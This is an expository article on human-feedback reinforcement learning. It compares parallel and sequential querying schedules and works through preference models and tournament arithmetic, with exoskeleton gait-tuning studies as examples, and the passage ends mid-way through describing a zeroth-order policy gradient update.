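# Parallel and sequential human feedback for choosing reinforcement learning policies

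## How human judgements of trajectories can choose a policy

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that its later behaviour scores higher. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge examples of the agent's behaviour instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of this method to two independent papers from 2011, and the training of language models later made it widely known. Human judgements are slow and cost money, so the designer has to decide how many to collect, and whether to ask for them all at once or let each question depend on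 the answers so far.

### A robot with twelve numbers to set

Cassie is a two-legged walking robot. Its controller continually compares the robot's motion with a planned gait and corrects the errors. Numbers called gains set how strongly it corrects each error. In *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences*, Csomay-Shanklin, Tucker and colleagues (2021) tuned twelve of these gains, including those for the roll of the pelvis and the length of the swinging leg. Each gain could take eight values, which gives 8^12, or about 69 billion, combinations.

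A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Cassie's policy is its controller, and the policy parameters are the twelve gains, which affect how the robot walks. A language model's policy parameters are its weights, which can number in the billions. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of situations and actions. For Cassie, it was about a minute of walking, and for a language model, it is a prompt and its response.

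Two runs with the same gains never match exactly, so one good minute does not make a good policy. The quantity that matters is an average, the policy's value:

V(θ) = average of r(τ) over the trajectories τ that the policy produces

Here θ stands for the policy parameters and r(τ) for the quality of one trajectory. Choosing a policy means looking for the θ with the highest value.

Sometimes r is easy to write down. In *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Kohl and Stone (2004) tuned a gait for Sony's robot dog, the Aibo, that also had twelve parameters. They cared only about forward speed, so each robot timed its own walk between two landmarks, and people stepped in only to change batteries. r is harder to write down for Cassie, because researchers on walking robots have no agreed numerical measure of good walking, or even of stable walking. The people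 who judged Cassie looked for smooth motor commands, steady position, quick response to steering, soft footfalls, little noise and a natural gait. A person can consider all of these at once, whereas a formula needs a measurement of each quality and a weight for it relative to the others.

Bad weights cause damage because the agent maximises the formula rather than what its designer intended. Kaufmann and colleagues describe agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Demonstrating the task often doesn't solve the problem, since nobody can show a robot with a non-human body how to move. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the human judge to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still tell the athlete what to improve.

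After each minute of walking, Cassie's operator answered two questions, one a comparison of whether this walk was better or worse than the last, and the other a rating of "very bad", "neutral" or "very good". A query is any such question, and the rater is the person who answers it. Over 100 trials and two hours, the robot went from jittering and wandering to a gait that the operator preferred to all the others. The researchers ran the experiment once with an expert and once with a novice, and it worked both times, though an expert had chosen the range of each gain beforehand. They did not try another tuning method on the same robot, so it is hard to tell whether 100 trials is few or many.

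### Two routes from judgement to policy

A direct method changes or selects the policy from human judgements without fitting a separate model of the reward. The simplest version is to run two policies, ask a rater which did better and keep the winner. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, take smaller steps. They nudge the policy parameters in a random direction, have raters compare the nudged policy with the original, and move the parameters according to the vote. Direct preference optimisation, now common for language models, is also a direct method. Cassie's tuning is a borderline direct method, because the algorithm did fit a function to the operator's answers. But that function estimated how much the operator would like a given setting of the gains. It could not score a trajectory, and no reinforcement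 learning followed.

The other route uses a reward model, a function that scores new trajectories without human input. The current policy produces trajectories, raters compare pairs of them, and a program fits the reward model so that the preferred trajectories get higher scores. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to score higher. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each change to the policy small. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes this pipeline as standard and identifies the collection of human data as its bottleneck.

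A reward model is useful mainly because it reduces the amount of human feedback needed. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could score. With a reward model, their raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Kaufmann and colleagues add that engineers can test the reward model on its own, and that the agent can keep training while the raters are away.

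The drawback is that the reward model may be wrong. Zhang and Ying note that many reward functions can explain the same answers. They also note that the trajectories change as the policy improves, so the model ends up scoring behaviour unlike anything the raters saw. This is one reason to keep collecting judgements online, on the current policy's behaviour, and not only offline, from a fixed dataset.

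Direct methods avoid a faulty reward model but have other problems. Zhang and Ying concede that their method needs many fresh answers throughout training. Other methods need fewer answers because they assume more about each one. Judging every action would be laborious, so *RoDiF* (2026), a method for fine-tuning robot policies, takes comparisons of whole trajectories and treats each action in the winning trajectory as probably better than the matching action in the losing one. If a robot stumbles early but recovers well enough to win, *RoDiF* treats the stumble as probably better than the matching action too.

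### What one comparison says about quality

Both routes need a rule that connects the quality of two trajectories to the answer a rater is likely to give. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model. If trajectory A has quality r_A and trajectory B has quality r_B, then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A has quality 2 and B has quality 1. The difference is 1, so the rater picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Qualities of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Two equal trajectories give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The curve that turns the difference into a probability is called the link function. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, while other models use others, such as the cumulative normal curve.

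The designer can also use the formula to estimate the difference in quality from the raters' votes. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, the difference is about 1. A single vote for A could result from a large difference, a tiny one, or a mistake. With repeated answers, the designer can estimate how much better A is and be more certain that it is better at all.

The formula predicts that raters will almost always choose a trajectory that is far better than the other, but people sometimes misread a clip or press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. The 73% above then falls to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 71%, and the probability of choosing the better trajectory can't exceed 95%, however large the difference in quality.

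Ratings can also be inconsistent over time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined the feedback that 50 people gave to agents in three games, and found that nearly identical behaviour received very different scores at different moments. Some of this may reflect changes in the raters' standards more than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues describe trainers who praise an improvement when it is new and stop once the agent does it regularly. Comparisons should be less affected, since the rater judges both trajectories at the same moment.

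The simplest way to reduce noise is to have several raters answer the same query and take the majority answer. Suppose each vote is right 70% of the time and the votes are independent. With five raters, the probability that three, four or five are right is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With three raters, it is right about 78% of the time.

It is a strong assumption that raters make errors independently. Five raters who all like fast walking will make the same mistake. They also watch the same pair of trajectories, so if the worse policy does better by chance in that pair, all five will see it do better. The policies have to be run again to correct for this, however many votes are collected. Zhang and Ying's analysis has one error term that shrinks with more votes per pair and another that shrinks with more pairs of trajectories. Kohl and Stone used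 no raters but still ran every gait three times, because the dogs' times varied so much from run to run.

### What "parallel" can mean

A round is a set of queries that the designer chooses before seeing any of their answers. In parallel querying, the designer puts many queries into one round, while in sequential querying, the designer chooses each query or small batch based on earlier answers. Researchers use "parallel" for several arrangements, but not all of them reduce the number of rounds.

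Raters can answer different queries at the same time. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider earlier algorithms impractical because they need a person's answer at every step of learning. Their improved algorithm gathers a batch of trajectory pairs that raters can judge in parallel. This takes fewer rounds, but no query in the batch can be based on the answers to the others.

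A panel also gives feedback in parallel, but its members all answer the same query. Zhang and Ying simulated a panel of 1,000 raters who all judged one pair of trajectories at once. Using a panel makes the answer more reliable and multiplies the number of judgements without adding rounds. Simulated votes are free, but paying people for a thousand votes per pair would be the largest item in the budget.

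Several agents can also learn in parallel, each with its own raters. Zhang and Ying tried this by splitting their simulated panel among the agents. Learning was faster but settled on a worse policy, because dividing a fixed number of raters among more agents gave each agent fewer votes per pair, and so a less accurate estimate of how to change its policy.

### Judgements, rounds and elapsed time

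The feedback a method needs can be measured in at least three ways. The number of judgements determines how much the raters' labour costs. The number of rounds determines how often the process must stop and wait for answers before it can choose the next questions. The third measure, elapsed time, depends on both of these, on how many raters and machines are available, and on how long each trial takes.

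These can change independently, as the Aibo experiment shows, although it has no human judgements in it. Each iteration tested 15 gaits three times, or 45 runs, and took about seven and a half minutes with three dogs walking at once. Twenty-three iterations took about three hours. One dog would have needed nearly nine hours for the same runs in the same number of rounds.

The most time-consuming step also varies. Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips one or two seconds long, and the average answer took three to five seconds. On Cassie, walking took most of the two hours, since each trial lasted about a minute and the computer needed at most half a second to process an answer. Faster software would have saved almost no time there. Someone also has to put up with a robot's bad gaits during trials, a burden that none of the three counts includes. The algorithm for Cassie was designed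 to limit regret, the total quality lost during learning by trying policies worse than the best.

### Choosing among eight policies

Suppose there are eight candidate policies, one of which is best, and raters can compare only two at a time.

A knockout tournament among eight policies takes seven comparisons in three rounds. Four comparisons leave four policies, two more leave two, and a final one picks the winner. A running champion method compares the first two policies, then compares the winner of each comparison with the next policy. This also takes seven comparisons, but in seven rounds, because each comparison depends on the result of the previous one. Comparing all pairs takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons, which can all be made in a single round.

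To account for time, suppose a robot walks for one minute under each policy, so each comparison takes two minutes. A "station" is one robot with one rater.

| Schedule | Comparisons | Rounds | Minutes with one station | Minutes with four stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Running champion | 7 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| All pairs | 28 | 1 | 56 | 14 |

With one station, the knockout is no faster than the running champion, because a single rater makes the comparisons one after another in both. With four stations, it finishes in less than half the time. Comparing all pairs needs only one round but still takes 14 minutes with four stations, because there are more comparisons than stations. It would take 28 stations to finish in two minutes. If each new round adds a long delay, such as a day to retrain a model and brief the raters, the single round is by far the fastest, and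 the running champion takes a week.

If votes are noisy and each is right 70% of the time, the best policy wins the three comparisons it needs in the knockout with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Under the running champion procedure, its chance averages about 0.28 if the policies enter in random order, but depends heavily on when it enters. It needs only one win if it enters last, but seven in a row if it is in the opening pair, which lowers its chance to 0.08.

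Taking the majority of five votes raises the accuracy of each comparison to about 84%, so the best policy wins the knockout with probability 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.59. This requires 35 judgements instead of seven. There are still three rounds, and they need not take longer if all five raters watch the same walks. Raising the probability of winning above 0.9 takes 19 votes per comparison, or 133 judgements.

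Comparing all pairs once takes 28 judgements, nearly as many as the five-vote knockout, and spreads them evenly across good and bad policies. On average the best policy wins 4.9 of its seven comparisons and the second best wins 4.5, a small gap on which to base a choice. The knockout uses its later votes on policies that have already won a match, but comparing all pairs gives evidence about every policy, which helps if the aim is to rank them or fit a reward model.

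Treating every vote as 70% likely to be right is a simplification that probably makes the odds look worse than they are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 70% corresponds to a difference in quality of about 0.85. If neighbouring policies in the ranking differ by that much, policies two places apart differ by twice as much, and a single vote between them is right about 84% of the time. Mistakes therefore fall mostly on close pairs, where choosing the worse policy makes little difference.

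The trade-off grows with the number of candidates. With 64 policies, a knockout takes 63 comparisons in six rounds, a running champion takes 63 comparisons in 63 rounds, and comparing all pairs takes 2,016 comparisons in one round. Theorists have derived formal bounds on how few rounds are enough. But no schedule could try all 69 billion of Cassie's settings at a minute each. The operator's 100 trials were enough only because the algorithm used each answer to estimate the quality of similar, untried settings.

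## Tuning a walking exoskeleton one comparison at a time

An algorithm can use each answer to learn about untried settings, as Cassie's did. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) described an early version of this idea in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They kept a probability distribution over the policy parameters, updated it after each comparison, and used it to choose the next comparison. Their rater was a computer program. Other researchers later applied similar methods to exoskeletons, motorised frames that people wear on their limbs, where the rater judges a gait by walking in it.

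### A rater with a target policy in mind

In the method of Wilson and colleagues, a query is a pair of short trajectories that start from the same situation. The rater picks the one that looks more like the desired behaviour. The method assumes that the rater has a target policy in mind, with parameters that the learner cannot see. The rater tends to prefer the trajectory closer to the one the target policy would produce from the same starting situation.

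To measure how far apart two trajectories are, the method takes the difference between their situations and the difference between their actions at each step, and adds these up. Since policies act partly at random, it averages over many runs of the target policy. If d(A) is the average distance from trajectory A to the target policy's behaviour, then

P(rater prefers A) = Φ((d(B) − d(A)) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and σ sets how noisy the rater is. In the experiments σ is 1, so a trajectory one unit closer to the target wins 84% of the time, and a trajectory two units closer wins 98% of the time.

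The distribution starts as a broad bell curve around zero for every parameter. Each answer shifts probability towards the policies under which that answer was more likely. Suppose the target is either P or Q, with equal probability. If it is P, A is one unit closer to the target than B, and the rater prefers A with probability 0.84. If it is Q, B is half a unit closer, and the rater prefers A with probability 0.31. When the rater picks A, the probability of P rises from 0.5 to 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.31), or about 0.73. Real policies form a continuum and the resulting distribution has no simple formula, so a program draws a large sample of likely parameter values. The agent adopts the most probable policy in the sample.

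The hidden target is a strong assumption, because a person who can tell good cycling from bad may have no particular way of cycling in mind and may be pleased by one they had not thought of. The formula penalizes every departure from the target, even an improvement. It also adds up raw differences, so the designer's choice of units for speed and angle affects which trajectory counts as closer. Wilson and colleagues point out that a designer could use a more sophisticated distance.

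### Two rules for choosing the next query

The first rule, query by disagreement, avoids asking the rater to compare two nearly identical clips. The program randomly draws a starting situation, draws two policies from the current distribution, and simulates both policies from that situation. If their trajectories differ by more than a threshold, it shows them to the rater; otherwise it tries another situation. The threshold is about the distance at which a rater would answer correctly 95% of the time if one of the two policies were the target.

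The other rule, expected belief change, is more selective. The program assembles a set of candidate queries and estimates how much each possible answer to each query would change the distribution. It weights the two changes by the probability of each answer and asks the query with the largest expected change. In the example above, a query to which P and Q both predict the same answer would leave them at 50% each whatever the rater said, so this rule would not select it. The rule takes about ten times as much computing as the first one.

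Wilson and colleagues compared both rules with random queries on four standard simulated tasks. A random query compares two policies drawn from the original distribution, regardless of all earlier answers.

| Task | Policy parameters | Goal | Chosen queries against random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 12 | Swing a two-link robot into a handstand | Slightly better; 25 random queries were enough |
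| Mountain car | 16 | Rock a weak car back and forth until it climbs out of a valley | 50 queries by expected belief change matched more than 500 random ones |
| Cart-pole | 12 | Balance a pole on a moving cart | Much better |
| Bicycle | 100 | Keep a bicycle upright | About the same |

The agent learned the target policy in every task, even from random queries. The rules for choosing queries helped most where large regions of the parameter space produce almost the same behaviour, because random pairs from those regions look alike, so the answers carry little information. The bicycle task has by far the most parameters, but the rules helped little there. Its trials all began close to balance, where bad policies are easy to spot and good ones are not rare. So the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how much choosing queries carefully helps.

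The simulated rater measured distances to a hand-designed policy for each task and answered with the probabilities in the formula above. It behaved exactly as the learner assumed, which no person would. Choosing the queries reduced the number needed on the mountain car tenfold, but it took more rounds. Random queries don't depend on earlier answers, so 500 of them could go to a crowd of raters in a single round, while the 50 chosen queries needed 50 rounds.

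### Comparing gaits from inside the machine

Atalante is an exoskeleton for people who cannot walk unaided. It has 12 motor-driven joints and walks without crutches. Engineers compute a library of stable gaits for it in advance, which differ in features such as step length and step duration, but they have no formula for which gait is comfortable. Energy use is the usual measure for exoskeletons that assist a walking person, but it does not help here because Atalante does the walking. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) instead asked the wearers, using an algorithm called CoSpar.

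CoSpar assigns every gait an unknown utility, a number for how much the wearer likes it. It represents what the answers reveal about these utilities with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. The main assumption is that similar gaits have similar utilities. For two gaits x and y, the correlation between their utilities before any answers is

exp(−½ × sum over the parameters of ((x_i − y_i) / ℓ)²)

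The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the similarity fades. In the first experiment it was 3 centimetres, so two step lengths one centimetre apart have a correlation of about 0.95, and the shortest and longest, 10 centimetres apart, have almost none. An answer about one gait therefore also shifts the estimates for similar gaits.

The program chooses the next gait by drawing one utility function at random from the distribution and finding its highest point. Early on, the draws differ widely, so the wearer tries very different gaits. As answers accumulate, the draws become more similar and the gaits cluster around the wearer's favourites. By design, the program never estimates the utility of unpleasant gaits accurately, because that would require the wearer to walk in them.

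The wearer walks for as long as they like and then compares the gait with the previous one from memory, or reports no preference. This takes less walking than testing gaits in separate pairs, because 20 trials give up to 19 comparisons instead of 10.

Wearers can also suggest a correction, which Tucker and colleagues call coactive feedback. They can ask for a longer or shorter step, which changes the length by 20% of the range, or a slightly longer or shorter one, which changes it by 10%. The program records the suggestion as another comparison, in which the wearer prefers the suggested gait to the one just walked. Because the wearer has not tried the suggested gait, the designer can give this comparison less weight. The program then updates the distribution with all the answers, using the same cumulative normal link function as Wilson's, and the loop repeats.

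Suggestions sped up learning in every simulation, but the simulated wearer calculated which change would improve the gait and always suggested it, whereas real wearers have to guess about gaits they haven't felt.

Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials with 15 possible step lengths. CoSpar then picked three step lengths, from the top, middle and bottom of its estimated utilities, and the wearers ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the estimates. One wearer repeated the test with two parameters at a time, first step length and duration, then step length and width, and the rankings matched again. However, the best and worst of 15 gaits should be easy to tell apart, so these tests are stronger evidence that CoSpar found the right region than that it found the best gait within it.

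CoSpar is an instance of preferential Bayesian optimisation. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation tunes a system when only a few trials are practical. It fits a probabilistic model to the trials so far and uses the model to choose the next one. The preferential version learns from comparisons instead of measurements. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites González and colleagues (2017) for this version and explains that it appeals to engineers because they often end up tuning the formula that scores a controller rather than the controller itself. Other preferential methods choose their comparisons differently. EUBO, for example, looks for the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. In simulated controller tuning, it satisfied user preferences sooner than random search.

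### From two parameters to six

CoSpar keeps an estimate for every gait in the library and its correlation with every other gait. Fifteen step lengths and 10 durations give 150 gaits and 22,500 correlations. Six parameters with ten values each give a million gaits and a trillion correlations, about eight terabytes, which the program would have to process again after every answer. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that CoSpar became inconveniently slow with four parameters and unworkable with five.

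Tucker and colleagues' later algorithm, LineCoSpar, searches along one line at a time. Before each trial, the program draws a line in a random direction through the gait with the highest estimated utility. It updates its estimates only for evenly spaced points on this line and for gaits that already have feedback. If the line has ten points, the program updates estimates for at most 10 + 2 × 29, or 68, gaits at the thirtieth trial, however many parameters there are. The next line points in another direction, so the search can eventually adjust every parameter. They also replaced the cumulative normal link function with the logistic curve, which worked better in simulation.

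LineCoSpar tuned the length, duration, width and maximum height of steps and the roll and pitch of the pelvis for six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton. Each session took about two hours, half of it preparation, and included 30 trials. The wearers then compared their predicted favourite with four random gaits, without knowing that the tuning had ended. Four wearers preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one preferred it only once. In total, the predicted gait won 20 of 24 comparisons, where guessing would average 12. This is encouraging for an hour of walking, but random gaits are an easy comparison, since a gait better than five sixths of the others would do about as well.

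The lines reduce the computing, but they do not make each answer more informative. In the correlation formula, differences add up across parameters. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, simulated wearers with a length scale of 0.3 of each parameter's range. At that length scale, two settings that differ by 0.3 of the range in one parameter have a correlation of 0.61. The correlation drops to 0.05 if they differ by that much in six parameters, and to 0.002 if they do in twelve. An answer about one setting then gives almost no information about most of the others. Thirty trials can still be enough when preferences have a simpler structure, for instance if people who like short steps also like quick ones. For a neural network with millions of weights, it's hard to see how a preference model over the weights could learn anything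 useful from a few hundred answers.

Local search avoids the problem because it does not model the whole space of settings. The method in *Human-in-the-loop* (2025) alters the controller's input slightly at each step, and the user compares two consecutive runs. The answer indicates which way to move the input next. Because the search only takes small steps, it can settle on a setting that is better than its neighbours but worse than one further away.

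In the method of Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), the rater ranks each new policy the agent demonstrates against earlier ones, and the agent uses the rankings to build the next candidate. Wilson and colleagues describe the rater's preferences in this method as concerning how often a policy visits different situations. The estimate of those preferences therefore depends on a description of behaviour, which can stay the same size when the policy gains more parameters. However, the rater has to watch trajectories long enough to show which situations the policy visits, whereas Wilson's raters need only short clips.

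Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, combine a global model with a local search. Their hip exoskeleton has six parameters, which shape the torque the motors apply over each stride. Before each comparison, the program draws 90% of its candidate settings from a bell curve centred on the settings the wearer seems to like, and the rest from the whole range. It then picks two candidates from this pool, using a larger allowance for uncertainty for one to make that choice more exploratory. The allowance shrinks over the session.

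Five able-bodied people made 20 comparisons at each of three walking speeds. They preferred the tuned setting to a random one 90.7% of the time. When the procedure was repeated without the concentrated sampling, the estimates were still fluctuating after 20 comparisons. In two wearers, the resulting settings also produced peak muscle activity that was 5.8% higher at one speed and 20.5% higher at another. This suggests that concentrated sampling helps, but two people is a very small sample, and muscle activity is not the same as preference.

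### One body, one gait at a time

A wearer can walk in only one gait at a time, so the trials have to follow one another, but a designer could still fix all 30 gaits in advance and collect the answers as a single round. This would save no time, because the wearer would still spend an hour walking, just as the knockout tournament saved no time with one station. Choosing each gait after the previous answer takes only a moment of computing and spares the wearer some of the bad gaits.

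Recruiting more raters does not help much either. Combining five people's votes on a video of a robot can reduce noise, but five exoskeleton wearers have different bodies and tastes. Tucker and colleagues tested simple formulas against their wearers' answers. A formula that favours dynamic walking, in which the body tips forward from step to step, predicted all of one wearer's answers but only one in eight of another's. A formula that favours keeping the body's weight above the feet predicted all of the second wearer's answers and half of the first's. A majority vote among such wearers would choose a gait that suits some of them but not others.

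Data from earlier wearers can still give a new wearer a better starting point. *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, from the University of Michigan, describes an ankle exoskeleton whose designers trained a neural network on previous users' preferences. An evolutionary algorithm generates variations on settings those users liked, the network ranks them, and the new wearer compares a highly ranked one with their own previous choice. The designers can collect the training data from many people in parallel, so part of the work happens before the new wearer's session. Liu and colleagues list 50 iterations for this method, which tunes four parameters, and 20 for their own, which tunes six, so a better starting point does not guarantee a short session. They also argue that such data is often impractical to collect in rehabilitation.

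Tucker and colleagues expected that comparing each gait with as many earlier ones as possible would minimise the number of trials, but their wearers had difficulty remembering more than two gaits, so they asked them to compare each gait only with the previous one. In the LineCoSpar experiments, wearers who were unsure could repeat a gait, which meant more walking. Comparing each gait with the last one also means that the newer gait always comes second. It may therefore feel better only because the wearer is getting used to the machine, or worse because the wearer is tiring.

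A batch version of preferential Bayesian optimisation chooses several settings before hearing about any of them. CoSpar can do this by drawing several utility functions from the distribution and taking the highest point of each. The draws usually differ while the program is uncertain, so the batch covers a range of gaits without any special rule to keep them apart. Tucker and colleagues simulated three schedules on 100 artificial utility functions, with 150 gait trials in each:

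| Schedule | Rounds | Comparisons from 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Two new gaits per round | 75 | 75 |
| Three new gaits per round, all compared | 50 | 150 |
| One new gait, compared with the last | 150 | 149 |

Learning was slowest with two new gaits per round, the schedule with the fewest comparisons. Batches of three provide as many comparisons as the fully sequential schedule in a third of the rounds. This would help if three simulators or robots could run at once. But a wearer would walk just as much and have to remember three gaits, so the human experiments used the sequential schedule.

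### Making the sessions shorter

Fatigue has shaped the more recent studies as much as the algorithms have. Liu and colleagues gave their wearers a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept each day under two hours. A session of tuning and validation at one speed took about 21 minutes. *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit* (2025) used forced choices between settings because lifting is tiring both mentally and physically. By Liu's count, the study tuned only two parameters, in 12 iterations.

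Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, shortened the session by simplifying the preference model. They described each torque profile with six features and assumed that its utility is a weighted sum of them, so the program had to learn only six weights. Eight healthy people each made 12 comparisons from a pool of 40 random profiles. For each comparison, they walked for 20 seconds with one profile, five seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with the other, for a total of about nine minutes of walking per person. The researchers chose these times from a pilot study to avoid fatigue and keep wearers from forgetting the first profile.

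A weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily as a feature increases, so it cannot represent a wearer who likes a medium torque and dislikes both weak and strong ones. The program also picks the best of only 40 profiles, which may not be the best possible. In the validation, most wearers preferred the profile chosen for them to altered versions of it, but the test failed for four of the eight when the alteration changed how quickly the torque rose. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people hardly notice the rise time once the peak has the right strength and timing. If they're right, a designer could fix the rise times and use the comparisons to tune the other four features.

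Wearers can also tune an exoskeleton without an algorithm. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 healthy people a thumbstick remote control for four timings of a hip exoskeleton and let them experiment until they were satisfied. This took 10.9 minutes on average, and a typical wearer tried about 30 settings. They nearly always changed one timing at a time. Walking with the chosen setting took 16.6% less energy than walking with the exoskeleton's torque at zero.

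This is a useful baseline for methods that choose queries automatically. Wearers tuned four parameters in about half the time that Liu's wearers needed for six, although the devices and stopping rules differ too much for a fair comparison. When Schäfer and colleagues shifted the preferred timings by up to 8% of a stride, energy use did not change significantly. If comfort is equally insensitive to such shifts, many settings are nearly as good as the best one, and a wearer or an algorithm can find one of them quickly. Adjusting one parameter at a time becomes laborious when there are many parameters or when they interact, and Schäfer and colleagues think that some guidance would make the search more systematic.

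The best setting may change with walking speed and load, which multiplies the number of comparisons needed. Liu's wearers started again at every speed. Baek and colleagues add the speed or load to the inputs of the Gaussian process, so that an answer at one speed also counts, with less weight, at similar speeds. They tested this on recorded preferences from nine healthy adults with ankle or elbow exoskeletons. With only five trials in each condition, the correlation between the estimated utilities and those from the full data rose from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. The method needed about 37% fewer trials for the ankle and 17% fewer for the elbow than learning each condition separately to the same accuracy.

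In the simulations, sharing answers made the estimates worse when preferences at neighbouring speeds had little in common. The human results come from reanalysing earlier answers, and nobody has yet shown that tuning finishes sooner when the wearer's next setting depends on the shared model.

### When the wearer's preference changes

Nearly all of these studies used healthy people, and patients may answer differently, though they can be consistent on a simple question. In *Patient-Preferred Prosthetic Ankle-Foot Alignment for Ramps and Level-Ground Walking*, seven people with a below-knee amputation walked on a motorised ankle set at various angles and said which way they wanted it tilted. When the angle was 1.5° from their preference, they asked for a change in the right direction 84% of the time. This 1.5° is one σ in Wilson's formula.

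Preferences between whole controllers may be less stable. *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control* reports on a person who made large changes to a powered knee-ankle prosthesis and could easily feel the differences, but preferred the original walking controller in a blind test. The researchers attribute this mainly to long experience with the original and too little time with the new settings. If they are right, extra comparisons in the same session would not have helped much, because the wearer first needed more practice with the new settings.

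Patients' preferences can also differ from what helps them. Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, measured both in nine stroke survivors wearing a device that stimulates the muscles for pushing off with the foot. They found enough conflict between the two to propose methods that tune for both.

A changing user makes tuning difficult whether the feedback is a preference or a physical measurement. *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* (2026) reports that optimisers that search for a single best setting have reduced the energy used in walking with exoskeletons but have not outperformed generic settings for prosthesis users. This is probably because users' movements and aims change as they adapt to the device. CoSpar and related algorithms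 weight early and late answers equally, and Tucker and colleagues listed changing preferences as a problem for future work.

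## Comparing a policy with altered copies of itself, in sequence and in parallel

A preference model like those used to tune exoskeletons learns very little from each answer when a policy has hundreds or thousands of parameters. A designer can instead search locally by altering the policy slightly, asking raters whether the altered copy behaves better, and updating the parameters based on their answers. Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so updates must happen in sequence. But within an update, several altered copies can run in parallel, and many raters can judge many trajectories at the same time.

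### Earlier methods without a reward model

An evolution strategy is the simplest search of this kind. The program changes the policy at random, a rater compares the altered copy with the original, and the program keeps the preferred one. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) list an evolutionary method by Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) among the early attempts and point out that such methods have little theory behind them. These methods also waste answers, because the policy stays where it was when the altered copy loses, even though the loss suggests that a step in the opposite direction would help.

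*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) presents BSAD, an algorithm for tasks small enough to list every situation in a table. BSAD starts at the last step of the task and compares the available actions in each situation until it finds, with high confidence, one that beats all the others. It then moves back one step and compares the actions there, following the actions already chosen for the later steps. Because BSAD ends each stage as soon as the winners are clear, it reached a good policy sooner in simulation than a version of PEPS, an earlier method that explores for a fixed period. BSAD uses the results so far to choose each comparison, which reduces the number of questions but requires many rounds. The amount of data it needs also grows with the number of situations and the cube of the number of actions, which makes it impractical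 for most robots.

The BSAD test showed that comparing too few trajectories can favor the worse action, a problem that also affects later methods. One action always earns 1. The other earns 10 with probability 0.1 and a little less than 1 otherwise, so it is better on average, but a rater who compares single trajectories will reject it nine times out of ten. Zhang and colleagues therefore had their simulated rater compare the average quality of two batches. A batch of four trajectories contains a 10 only 34% of the time, but a batch of seven does so 52% of the time, enough to win most comparisons. BSAD settled on the worse action with batches of two and four and found the better one with larger batches. Beyond a certain size, increasing the batch used more trajectories without improving the result.

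### One update, step by step

Zhang and Ying's zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG) works for policies too large for a table. The gradient is the list of rates at which the policy's value rises as each parameter increases. A zeroth-order method estimates it by comparing nearby points, without calculating any derivatives. Each update has five steps:

1. The program draws a random direction v of length 1 and creates an altered policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small distance.
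2. It runs both policies N times, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
3. A panel of M raters judges each pair, and the program records the share p who prefer the altered policy's trajectory.
4. It converts each share into a difference in quality by applying the link function in reverse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference is ln(p / (1 − p)).
5. It averages the N differences and moves the parameters:

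new θ = θ + α × (d / μ) × (average difference) × v

Here α is the learning rate and d is the number of parameters. Dividing by μ turns the difference into a slope. The factor d is needed because steps in random directions recover, on average, only 1/d of the gradient.

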